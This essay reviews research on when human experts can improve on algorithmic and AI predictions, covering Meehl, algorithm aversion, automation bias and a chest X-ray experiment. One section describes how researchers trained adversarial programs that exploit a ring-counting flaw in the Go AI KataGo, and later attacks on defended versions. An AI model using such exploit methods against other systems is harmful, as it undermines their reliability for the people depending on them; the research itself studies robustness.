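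Meehl ends his book by proposing that when clinicians insist a case is different, somebody should find out how often they are right when they say so. If they are still right less often than the table, he advises ignoring them. In the cinema example, though, the clinician's opinion is still informative, because the professor goes to the cinema on about 82% of the Fridays that the clinician calls exceptions and on about 91% of the others.

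### Experts who saw the formula's answer

Most of the studies in Grove's review compared clinicians and formulas working separately. In override studies, the expert sees the formula's answer before deciding. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe one by Leli and Filskov, on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule correctly identified 83% of new cases. Working from the same test results, experienced clinicians identified 58% and inexperienced ones 63%. When clinicians also saw the rule's conclusions, the experienced group identified 75% and the inexperienced group 68%. Their improvement seemed to depend on how much they relied on the rule, and both groups would have done better by always following it.

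Experiments with modern AI systems have produced a similar pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The review included 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

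| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were stronger | +0.46 |

AI help therefore made people more accurate on average, but using the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, would have been better still. The 95% confidence interval for the overall loss runs from −0.39 to −0.07. Results varied enormously between experiments, and sampling error accounts for only about 2% of that variation. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In open-ended tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the average was +0.19, but there were so few results that this could easily be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

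One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

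The bird result is a clear case of complementarity, because the AI provided useful information that people lacked and they used it well. The hotel result is harder to interpret. Suppose that fake and genuine reviews were equally common, that people's errors were independent of the AI's, and that people and the AI were each as accurate on fake reviews as on genuine ones. The AI's answer would then have about a 77% chance of being right when a person agreed with it and about a 69% chance when the person disagreed. The person's answer is informative, but the AI's is more likely to be right than wrong in both cases. So unless people also reported how sure they were, no rule for combining the two answers could get more than 73% of the reviews right.

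The AI systems in the review are also several years old, and today's are much stronger. There are probably more tasks now where the AI alone does better and letting people make the final decision lowers accuracy, whether or not they have residual information.

### How much a failed override proves

Failed overrides are evidence of efficiency only to the extent that they are more likely when the AI is efficient than when it is not. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that a particular AI system is efficient relative to a group of experts. If it is, overrides can help only by luck, so a study of them might find that they fail 95% of the time. If the AI can be improved, the experts have useful information, but they may still use it badly. Suppose their overrides then fail 80% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the AI is efficient is

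0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

Now suppose that the people combining the two judgments are skilled, and would fail only 10% of the time if the AI could be improved. The same failure would raise the probability of efficiency to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%.

These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the experts' skill at combining information. Given the long record of failure, the first calculation is more realistic than the second for most experts. Grove and Meehl cite research on the weaknesses of human judgment to explain why formulas win. The more convincing that explanation is, the less we can learn from a new failure about what the experts know, because experts with those weaknesses would probably fail whatever they knew. Someone can therefore accept everything Meehl said about clinicians' judgment and still doubt that his formulas were efficient.

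More failures would be stronger evidence of efficiency if they were independent. At the first set of rates, it would take 13 in a row to raise a 50% probability to 90%. But a group of doctors who overreact to worrying signs will do so in every study of them, so their second failure adds little evidence to the first. The 136 studies in Grove's review also can't simply be added together, because they concern different formulas. A parole table outperforming psychiatrists in Illinois is only weak evidence about whether a cardiologist can improve a heart-attack score.

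Under the same assumptions, a successful override is more informative than a failed one. Overrides succeed 5% of the time if the AI is efficient and 20% of the time if it isn't, so one success raises a 50% probability that the AI is improvable to 80%. For a failure to be as informative, someone has to rule out that the experts combined their judgments with the AI's predictions badly, for example by fitting a statistical rule to a long record of both.

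### Errors that nobody thought to look for

Even a skilled combiner can use only the judgments that people make. If nobody suspects that an AI makes a certain kind of error, no override will correct it, and no record of overrides will reveal it. KataGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go, had an error like this for years. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching ahead with a neural network that also estimates its chance of winning. When it searches a few thousand positions per move, it is far stronger than any human player.

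Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first learned to make KataGo end the game too early, which worked only when KataGo searched very little. After the researchers blocked that method, the attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. This won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

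KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. Anyone who knew the trick could therefore predict the direction of a very large error. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

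Go enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. If researchers had let professionals overrule KataGo's estimates in 2021, the professionals would very probably have made the estimates less accurate. The results would have looked like strong evidence of efficiency, although a player who knew one strategy could have corrected some of KataGo's most confident mistakes.

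KataGo's author, David Wu, offered an explanation in the comments on a 2023 post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. To see whether a group is in danger, a player counts the empty points next to it. Wu thinks that KataGo's network does this by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours. This gives correct totals for a group shaped like a branching tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating and count the same points again. He was more than 70% confident that this was roughly the cause.

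KataGo's developers have since added positions with rings to its training, and later versions easily beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against these versions and against two defences of their own. The first defence was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The second replaced the usual network design with a vision transformer, to check whether the usual design was to blame for the weakness.

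| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring. Another new attacker instead induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs made the original attack much less successful, but Tseng and colleagues note that it still misjudged some positions with rings. The defences do make attacks take more resources, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much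 more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo impractical.

Another commenter on the 2023 post objected that a training algorithm similar to KataGo's own, rather than people, found the weakness, and that it used a substantial amount of computing power. Wang and colleagues put it at about 14% of what KataGo's training had taken. The objection is fair about what Go players could have contributed by themselves in 2021. KataGo may have been close to efficient relative to them, but it wasn't efficient relative to a research team with computers, or to Pelrine once the team had found the weakness.

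One could also dismiss such positions as outside normal play. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Suppose that in one game in a thousand, KataGo gave itself a 99% chance of winning when the right figure was 3%. Correcting that mistake every time would reduce its mean squared error over all games by only about 0.0009, too little for most studies of overrides to detect. Someone who wants good estimates in ordinary games could therefore treat KataGo as efficient.

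*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) argues that a simple strategy can reliably produce these positions, however rare they are in human games. How much that matters outside Go depends on whether anyone has a reason to steer the AI into its mistakes. Patients don't usually fake their symptoms to distort a hospital's risk score, so errors that are rare may stay rare. But people who commit insurance fraud do try to get past the software that screens their claims, and once they discover a kind of claim it misjudges, that kind will soon make up far more than one claim in a thousand.

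## Experiments on distrusting and over-trusting algorithmic advice

When overrides fail in a hospital or a firm, it is hard to tell how much the staff knew. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups that get the same algorithm and the same kind of cases, and varying only how people see or use the advice. People's residual information then has about the same value in every group, so a group that does worse must be using the advice, or what it knows, less well.

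### Losing faith after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates. They and the model had the same facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they and the model had done. Other groups saw only their own results, only the model's, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

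Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model. People who had seen both the model's results and the human results were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen the model's results. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 40 percentage points in this experiment and roughly 13 to 24 points in three others. Yet across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

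People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but mostly stayed as confident in themselves after seeing their own larger errors. Unrealistic expectations may partly explain this. In one experiment, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Those with no practice expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6 correctly.

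The stakes were small, and the participants had no private facts, so they may have had little to add to the model. But they made worse choices after the practice rounds, even though the practice can only have increased what they knew. So the rate at which people reject an algorithm is a poor measure of how much they know.

### Letting people adjust the forecast a little

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment with 816 people, the size of the permitted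 adjustment hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of people when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly can be better than having them forecast without it, even if their adjustments are useless. If the model's errors are normally distributed, its average error of 17.5 percentiles implies a mean squared error of about 480. People who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average, which added at most 47 to the mean squared error if the model was efficient relative to them. Forecasts that people made without seeing the model's differed from the model's by 18.7 percentiles on average. Under the same assumption, using these forecasts instead of the model's would add at least 348.

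In the airline task, the kind of limit on changing the model's forecasts affected how well people did. One group could change only 10 of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount. They did about as badly as people who had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. A group that could change every forecast by up to five ranks did somewhat better. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the desire for some control isn't specific to algorithms.

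### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone saw the same number, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had. The effect also appeared in forecasts of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction.

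The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to favour the model until they saw it err. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found people readier to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves. However, Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people judging logic problems still preferred an "expert system" after seeing it err.

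People can also prefer algorithms to human advisers and still give algorithmic advice too little weight. The advice about the photograph was in fact the average of several hundred earlier guesses. Such an average is usually far more accurate than one person's guess, so someone who moves only 45% of the way towards it is probably giving it too little weight. National security professionals who made forecasts in their work relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In a study of only those professionals, their poor use of the advice could easily have looked like a lack of knowledge.

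### Missing the algorithm's mistakes

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias. Students performed a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges, which were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

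The gauges showed everything needed to correct the aid, so the aid was not efficient relative to a student who read them. But students who stopped reading the gauges could no longer correct its errors. Automation bias can therefore lead people to gather less information as well as to make less use of what they have. As a result, a study of people who have worked with an AI system for years may underestimate what they would notice without it.

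*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians had error-free advice, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21). If the whole difference came from the three cases with altered advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

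Unlike the flight experiment, this trial had no group that worked without advice. Some of the physicians who got an altered case wrong might have got it wrong unaided, so part of the 14-point difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. The trial does show that training didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice. Because the researchers inserted the errors, the result depends little on how good GPT-4o was, though better models will give physicians fewer errors to catch.

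*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They gave the predictions too little weight more because they were overconfident in their own judgment than because they doubted the AI. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases had almost no added benefit.

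### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Someone can give an algorithm about the right weight on average and still misuse it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. By design, they sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, so they could improve on its predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they knew something extra. As a result, they deferred too much when their information was valuable and too little when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

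A made-up example shows how harmful this can be. An algorithm forecasts sales perfectly in ordinary weeks. In one week in five, a local event missing from the algorithm's data moves sales up or down by 5 units. The shop's manager knows the size and direction of the effect, but her errors in predicting the ordinary level of sales have a standard deviation of 3 units.

| Final forecast | Mean squared error |
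|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 5.0 |
| Manager alone | 9.0 |
| Weight of 80% on the manager every week | 6.0 |
| Weight of 36% on the manager every week | 3.2 |
| Weight of 74% on the manager in event weeks, 0 in others | 1.3 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus the effect of the event | 0 |

The best constant weight on the manager's forecast is 36%. This weight moves the algorithm's forecast too little in event weeks and adds the manager's errors to it in ordinary weeks. A manager who gives her own forecast 80% every week does worse than the algorithm alone, even though she knows enough to remove all of the algorithm's errors.

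In the last row of the table, the manager contributes only what the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two ways of bringing people closer to this. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it used them. In another experiment, they encouraged participants to deviate from the algorithm based only on their private information, and error fell by 34%. These gains are hard to explain if people had nothing to add to the algorithm's predictions.

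Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, suggest asking people how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information they have and it lacks, and then using the answer as an input. They prove that random error in human judgment makes this adjustment more useful than the person's complete forecast. In the example, the manager would report "+5" or "−5" in event weeks and zero in the others, which leaves out her errors about ordinary sales.

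### When disagreeing is costly

People may also follow a recommendation that they correctly believe to be wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who treats the recommendation as a default and suffers an extra loss for any mistake made by departing from it. For example, a doctor might expect an audit or a complaint after such a mistake, or feel worse about it.

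Suppose that a needless test does 1 unit of harm and a missed disease does 4. A test is then worth ordering when the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If missing a disease after the software has recommended a test does another 5 units of harm to the doctor herself, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. A doctor who combines the recommendation with her own examination perfectly and arrives at 15% will order the test anyway, which looks like automation bias even though her beliefs are accurate.

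McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with a simple case. The person and the algorithm each see a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends the safe option when its number is at least one half and the risky option otherwise. Either mistake carries a loss of 1. Someone who always followed the algorithm would be wrong 25% of the time, and so would someone who ignored it. The table shows what happens when the person uses both sources correctly but faces an extra loss for mistakes made by going against the recommendation.

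| Extra cost of a mistake made against the advice | Share of cases overridden | Share of overrides that are right | Share of final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 15.6% |
| 8 | 5% | 95% | 20.5% |

As the burden of disagreeing grows, the person overrides only when nearly certain, so the overrides become more accurate while the overall decisions get worse. In this model, if a hospital's doctors rarely override but are right 95% of the time when they do, their accuracy may be a sign that they override too seldom.

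McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should make fewer recommendations if people are reluctant to reject them, and none when its prediction is uncertain. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tests a related idea in an online experiment where each person made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants were randomly assigned different versions of the algorithm. The most successful version was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice mainly when they were uncertain. People who used it did better than people without advice and better than any of the algorithms alone. So the participants' own judgment added something, although a study that used only one of the less successful versions might not have shown this.

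### Telling the errors apart in the records

Many organisations record only the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the outcome. Rare overrides could then mean that the AI is efficient, that staff have stopped checking it, or that they are afraid to disagree. Frequent, unsuccessful overrides could mean that staff know nothing useful or that they distrust the AI too much. Over-trust and excessive distrust also have other signs, but an organisation needs more data to see most of them.

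| Error | Pattern of overrides | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm aversion | Many, mostly needless | People give the advice less weight than its record justifies, and less still after seeing it err |
| Automation bias | Few, and the AI's mistakes get through | People catch the same mistakes when they work without the AI |
| Constant weighting | Unrelated to who knows more | People move the same fraction of the way towards the advice whether or not they have private facts |
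| Costly disagreement | Few, but mostly right | People's stated probabilities conflict with their decisions, and they override more once they are safe from blame |

The most useful addition is the person's own judgment before they see the advice. For numerical forecasts, the weight they give the advice in a particular case is then

(final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast).

If a nurse first expects a patient to stay 4 days, the software predicts 8, and she settles on 5, she has given the software a weight of one quarter. One case reveals little, and the ratio is unreliable when the two forecasts are close. But the hospital can average the weights over many cases and compare the result with the best weight, estimated from past outcomes, as economists have done for radiologists. An average below the best weight suggests aversion, and one above it suggests automation bias.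 To detect constant weighting, the hospital also needs to know which cases involved facts that the software lacked. The nurse could tick a box for these cases before seeing the prediction.

The first judgment has to come before the advice, because people's forecasts shift towards a number they have already seen. In Dietvorst and colleagues' maths-test experiment, people who saw the model's forecast first and could use it freely ended up 8.2 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. But asking staff for a first judgment might make them more careful, or more stubborn. An organisation could check this by hiding the advice until staff have given a first judgment in a random sample of low-risk cases, then comparing the results with its usual practice. It could also insert known errors into the advice to see whether people catch them, though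 in medicine it should do this only in simulated cases.

If people's judgments are recorded before they see the AI's advice, an analyst can also use Guo and colleagues' comparison of models with and without the human's input to test whether those judgments contain information the AI's output lacks. This works even if the overrides turned out badly. The test is much harder to run in a hospital that displays the risk score as soon as a doctor opens the file, because the score has already influenced every judgment in its records.

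## Radiologists who had useful information but combined it badly

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did much of what a hospital would need to do to find out why overrides fail. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they recorded radiologists' opinions of the same chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. A simple formula that combined their unaided opinions with the AI's predictions did better than the AI alone.

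### The experiment

Most of the 227 professional radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a hospital group in Vietnam. Together they assessed 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung might be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if they don't. The AI, a Stanford system called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history was contextual information.

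For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

There were three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients once, 15 in each of the four conditions. The 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gaps were meant to let them forget earlier assessments, and seem to have worked, because their assessments moved towards the AI predictions they were currently shown but not towards those from earlier sessions. The other 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

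Nobody knew for certain what was wrong with each patient. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients whose X-rays already look worrying. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read every case with the patient's history and estimate the probability of each finding. They counted a finding as present if the average of the five estimates was above 50%, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

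### More accurate than most radiologists, but not efficient

The researchers compared accuracy using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of the extra information using the gap between each radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, counted as 0 or 1. The average gap was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Clinical history reduced it by 4.0%. The AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which is no measurable difference. Radiologists hadn't ignored the predictions, since their probabilities ended up about 18% closer to the AI's.

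This lack of improvement is very weak evidence about the AI's efficiency. Most of the radiologists could have been more accurate by copying the AI, so they must have used its predictions badly, whatever else they knew.

The stronger evidence comes from combining the AI's predictions with reports that radiologists had made with the history but without the AI. The researchers did this with a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The combined score had an AUC of 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists achieved. If the AI had been efficient relative to the radiologists, adding their reports could not have improved its predictions.

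The formula can't have gained just by correcting scores that were too high or too low for everyone, because that leaves the ranking of patients unchanged and AUC depends only on the ranking. Overfitting is also unlikely to explain much of the gain. The researchers calculated the AUC from the same cases they had used to fit the formula, which tends to inflate it, but they fitted only three coefficients to about 10,000 reports, so the formula had little room to fit noise.

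The raw reports also show that radiologists could tell apart patients whom the AI scored alike. Among cases with similar AI predictions, radiologists who hadn't seen those predictions gave higher probabilities to findings the panel later judged present than to those it judged absent.

The radiologists may not have had this advantage for every condition. For a collapsed lung, the AI and the combination each beat 43% of radiologists. For fluid around the lungs, each beat 54%. The AI may have been close to efficient on these conditions, even though it was no better than a typical radiologist.

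### What the panel can and can't show

The panel consisted of radiologists, so it may have shared the participants' mistakes. If radiologists generally mistake a certain harmless shadow for disease, a participant's report would help predict the panel's verdict without telling us anything about the patient. The rise from 0.85 to 0.88 is therefore evidence of residual information about what experts would conclude, and it is evidence of residual information about the patients only to the extent that those experts were right.

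Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards, including some built from the participants' own opinions. When they measured a radiologist's accuracy against one of those, they left out that radiologist's opinion. The last column shows how much clinical history changed the average gap, with a standard error of 0.004 in each row.

| Standard | Radiologists the AI beat | Radiologists the combination beat | Effect of history |
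|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 78% | 86% | −0.009 |
| Expert panel, finding present above 30% | 78% | 90% | −0.011 |
| Expert panel, clear cases only | 61% | 62% | −0.004 |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | 63% | −0.014 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | 65% | +0.003 |

The combination ranks above the AI in every row, but only barely in the clear cases, where the five experts' average was statistically distinguishable from 50%. Much of what the radiologists added therefore seems to concern patients the experts were unsure about, and the panel is least trustworthy for those patients.

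The AI's lead over the radiologists is less robust. It disappears when other participants provide the reference standard, perhaps because radiologists who think alike score better against such a standard. The benefit of clinical history also disappears when the standard comes from people who saw only the X-ray, since a patient's notes are of little help in predicting the opinion of someone who hasn't read them. This suggests that some of the 4.0% came from reading the same notes as the panel, so I wouldn't base the case against efficiency on that figure.

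### How the radiologists used the AI's evidence

To find out what went wrong, the researchers modelled how each radiologist's opinion changed. They worked in odds, where a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

"Own odds" come from the radiologist's opinion without the AI. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts the AI's evidence only for what it adds to what the reasoner has already seen.

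The data came from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a finding is present, and the AI's prediction is nine times more likely if it is present than if it is absent. She should move to 90%, but at b = 0.26 she moves only to 64%. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b being smaller than d. This result fits the laboratory finding that people often give algorithmic advice too little weight.

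The researchers also tested whether radiologists allowed for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Both look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already seen much of the AI's evidence. In one version of the model, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as if it came from an independent source. In two others, they discount it for what they have already seen, either for the finding in question or for all the patient's findings. The independent-source version fitted much better, so the radiologists showed correlation neglect. That version's misfit score was 3.25, against 32.2 and 29.3 for the others, a difference far too large to be chance.

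The mistake is clearest when the AI's prediction is intermediate. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding and a well-calibrated AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. By itself, that prediction is mild evidence for the finding. But if a radiologist has already noticed a shadow for which the AI usually predicts 60%, the 30% suggests that the AI's prediction also reflects evidence against the finding, so she should lower her estimate. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, although ideal reasoning would have lowered them.

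Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and became more accurate in those cases. So although fear of being blamed for a missed diagnosis might also make them raise their estimates, it didn't stop the AI from helping them rule findings out.

The evidence for correlation neglect is better than the evidence for automation neglect. The radiologists' probabilities averaged 23%, although the panel judged only about 15% of the findings present. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's own reports for this kind of error, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, making them nearly equal. The face-value version still fitted best. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's numbers meant.

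### Why double-counting can do harm when distrust alone can't

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a certain shadow is six times as likely to appear when the finding is present. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by six, which gives 2 to 3, or 40%. The AI's estimate is also 40%, and she now has to decide whether it should change her own.

Her new estimate should depend on what the AI detected, but she can't tell that from the number on her screen. If the AI detected a different and independent sign of the same strength, she should multiply her odds by six again, giving 4 to 1, or 80%. If it detected the same shadow, she has learned nothing and should stay at 40%.

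Suppose she always treats the AI's evidence as new. For d = 1, the table shows her final estimate and how much her mean squared error exceeds that of an ideal reasoner.

| Weight on the AI's evidence (b) | Final probability | Extra error if the sign is new | Extra error if it is the same shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 52% | 0.081 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |

When the sign is new, a radiologist who gives it too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she is still better off than if she had never seen the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that if d = 1 and underweighting is the only error, then whenever the AI changes a radiologist's decision, the new decision is the one an ideal reasoner would make.

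When the AI saw the same shadow, any weight makes her worse off. Even a weight of 0.26 moves her estimate from 40% to 52%, which would change her decision if she orders follow-up above 50%.

Both effects appear in the repeat readings. For each case, the researchers worked out how taking the AI at face value would change the radiologist's assessment. In about a quarter of cases, it would move the radiologist in the right direction and no further than it should. Seeing the AI's prediction in those cases reduced the average gap from the panel by 0.095. In about half, it would move the radiologist in the right direction but possibly too far, and the gap grew by 0.032. In the remaining 22.5%, it would move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the gap grew by 0.042. Across all cases, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, so an accurate AI could have no average effect even though the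 radiologists were paying attention to it.

An ideal reasoner would have gained in all three groups. Weighting the researchers' estimates by group size gives a reduction of about 0.077, or roughly a third of the original gap. That is a large missed gain, although it overstates the value of combining the two sources because part of it would come from correcting the radiologists' own inflated probabilities.

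### Separate the roles or train the radiologists?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. The AI alone did better than assisted radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working without it did better than the AI, and seeing its predictions made their assessments worse.

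The researchers then calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction, the harm from errors and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence ideally, a radiologist with the AI would be the best choice for many more patients.

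Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol made a broader case for separate roles in a 2025 editorial. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news story from a radiologists' society. They propose three arrangements:

- The AI prepares the clinical context from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
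- The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital sends some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

The editorial argues that combining radiologists' work with AI's invites both automation neglect and automation bias, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he finds allocating cases the most promising of the three proposed arrangements. The experiment is relevant only to that one, because nobody in it used AI to prepare records or draft reports. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes before choosing an arrangement.

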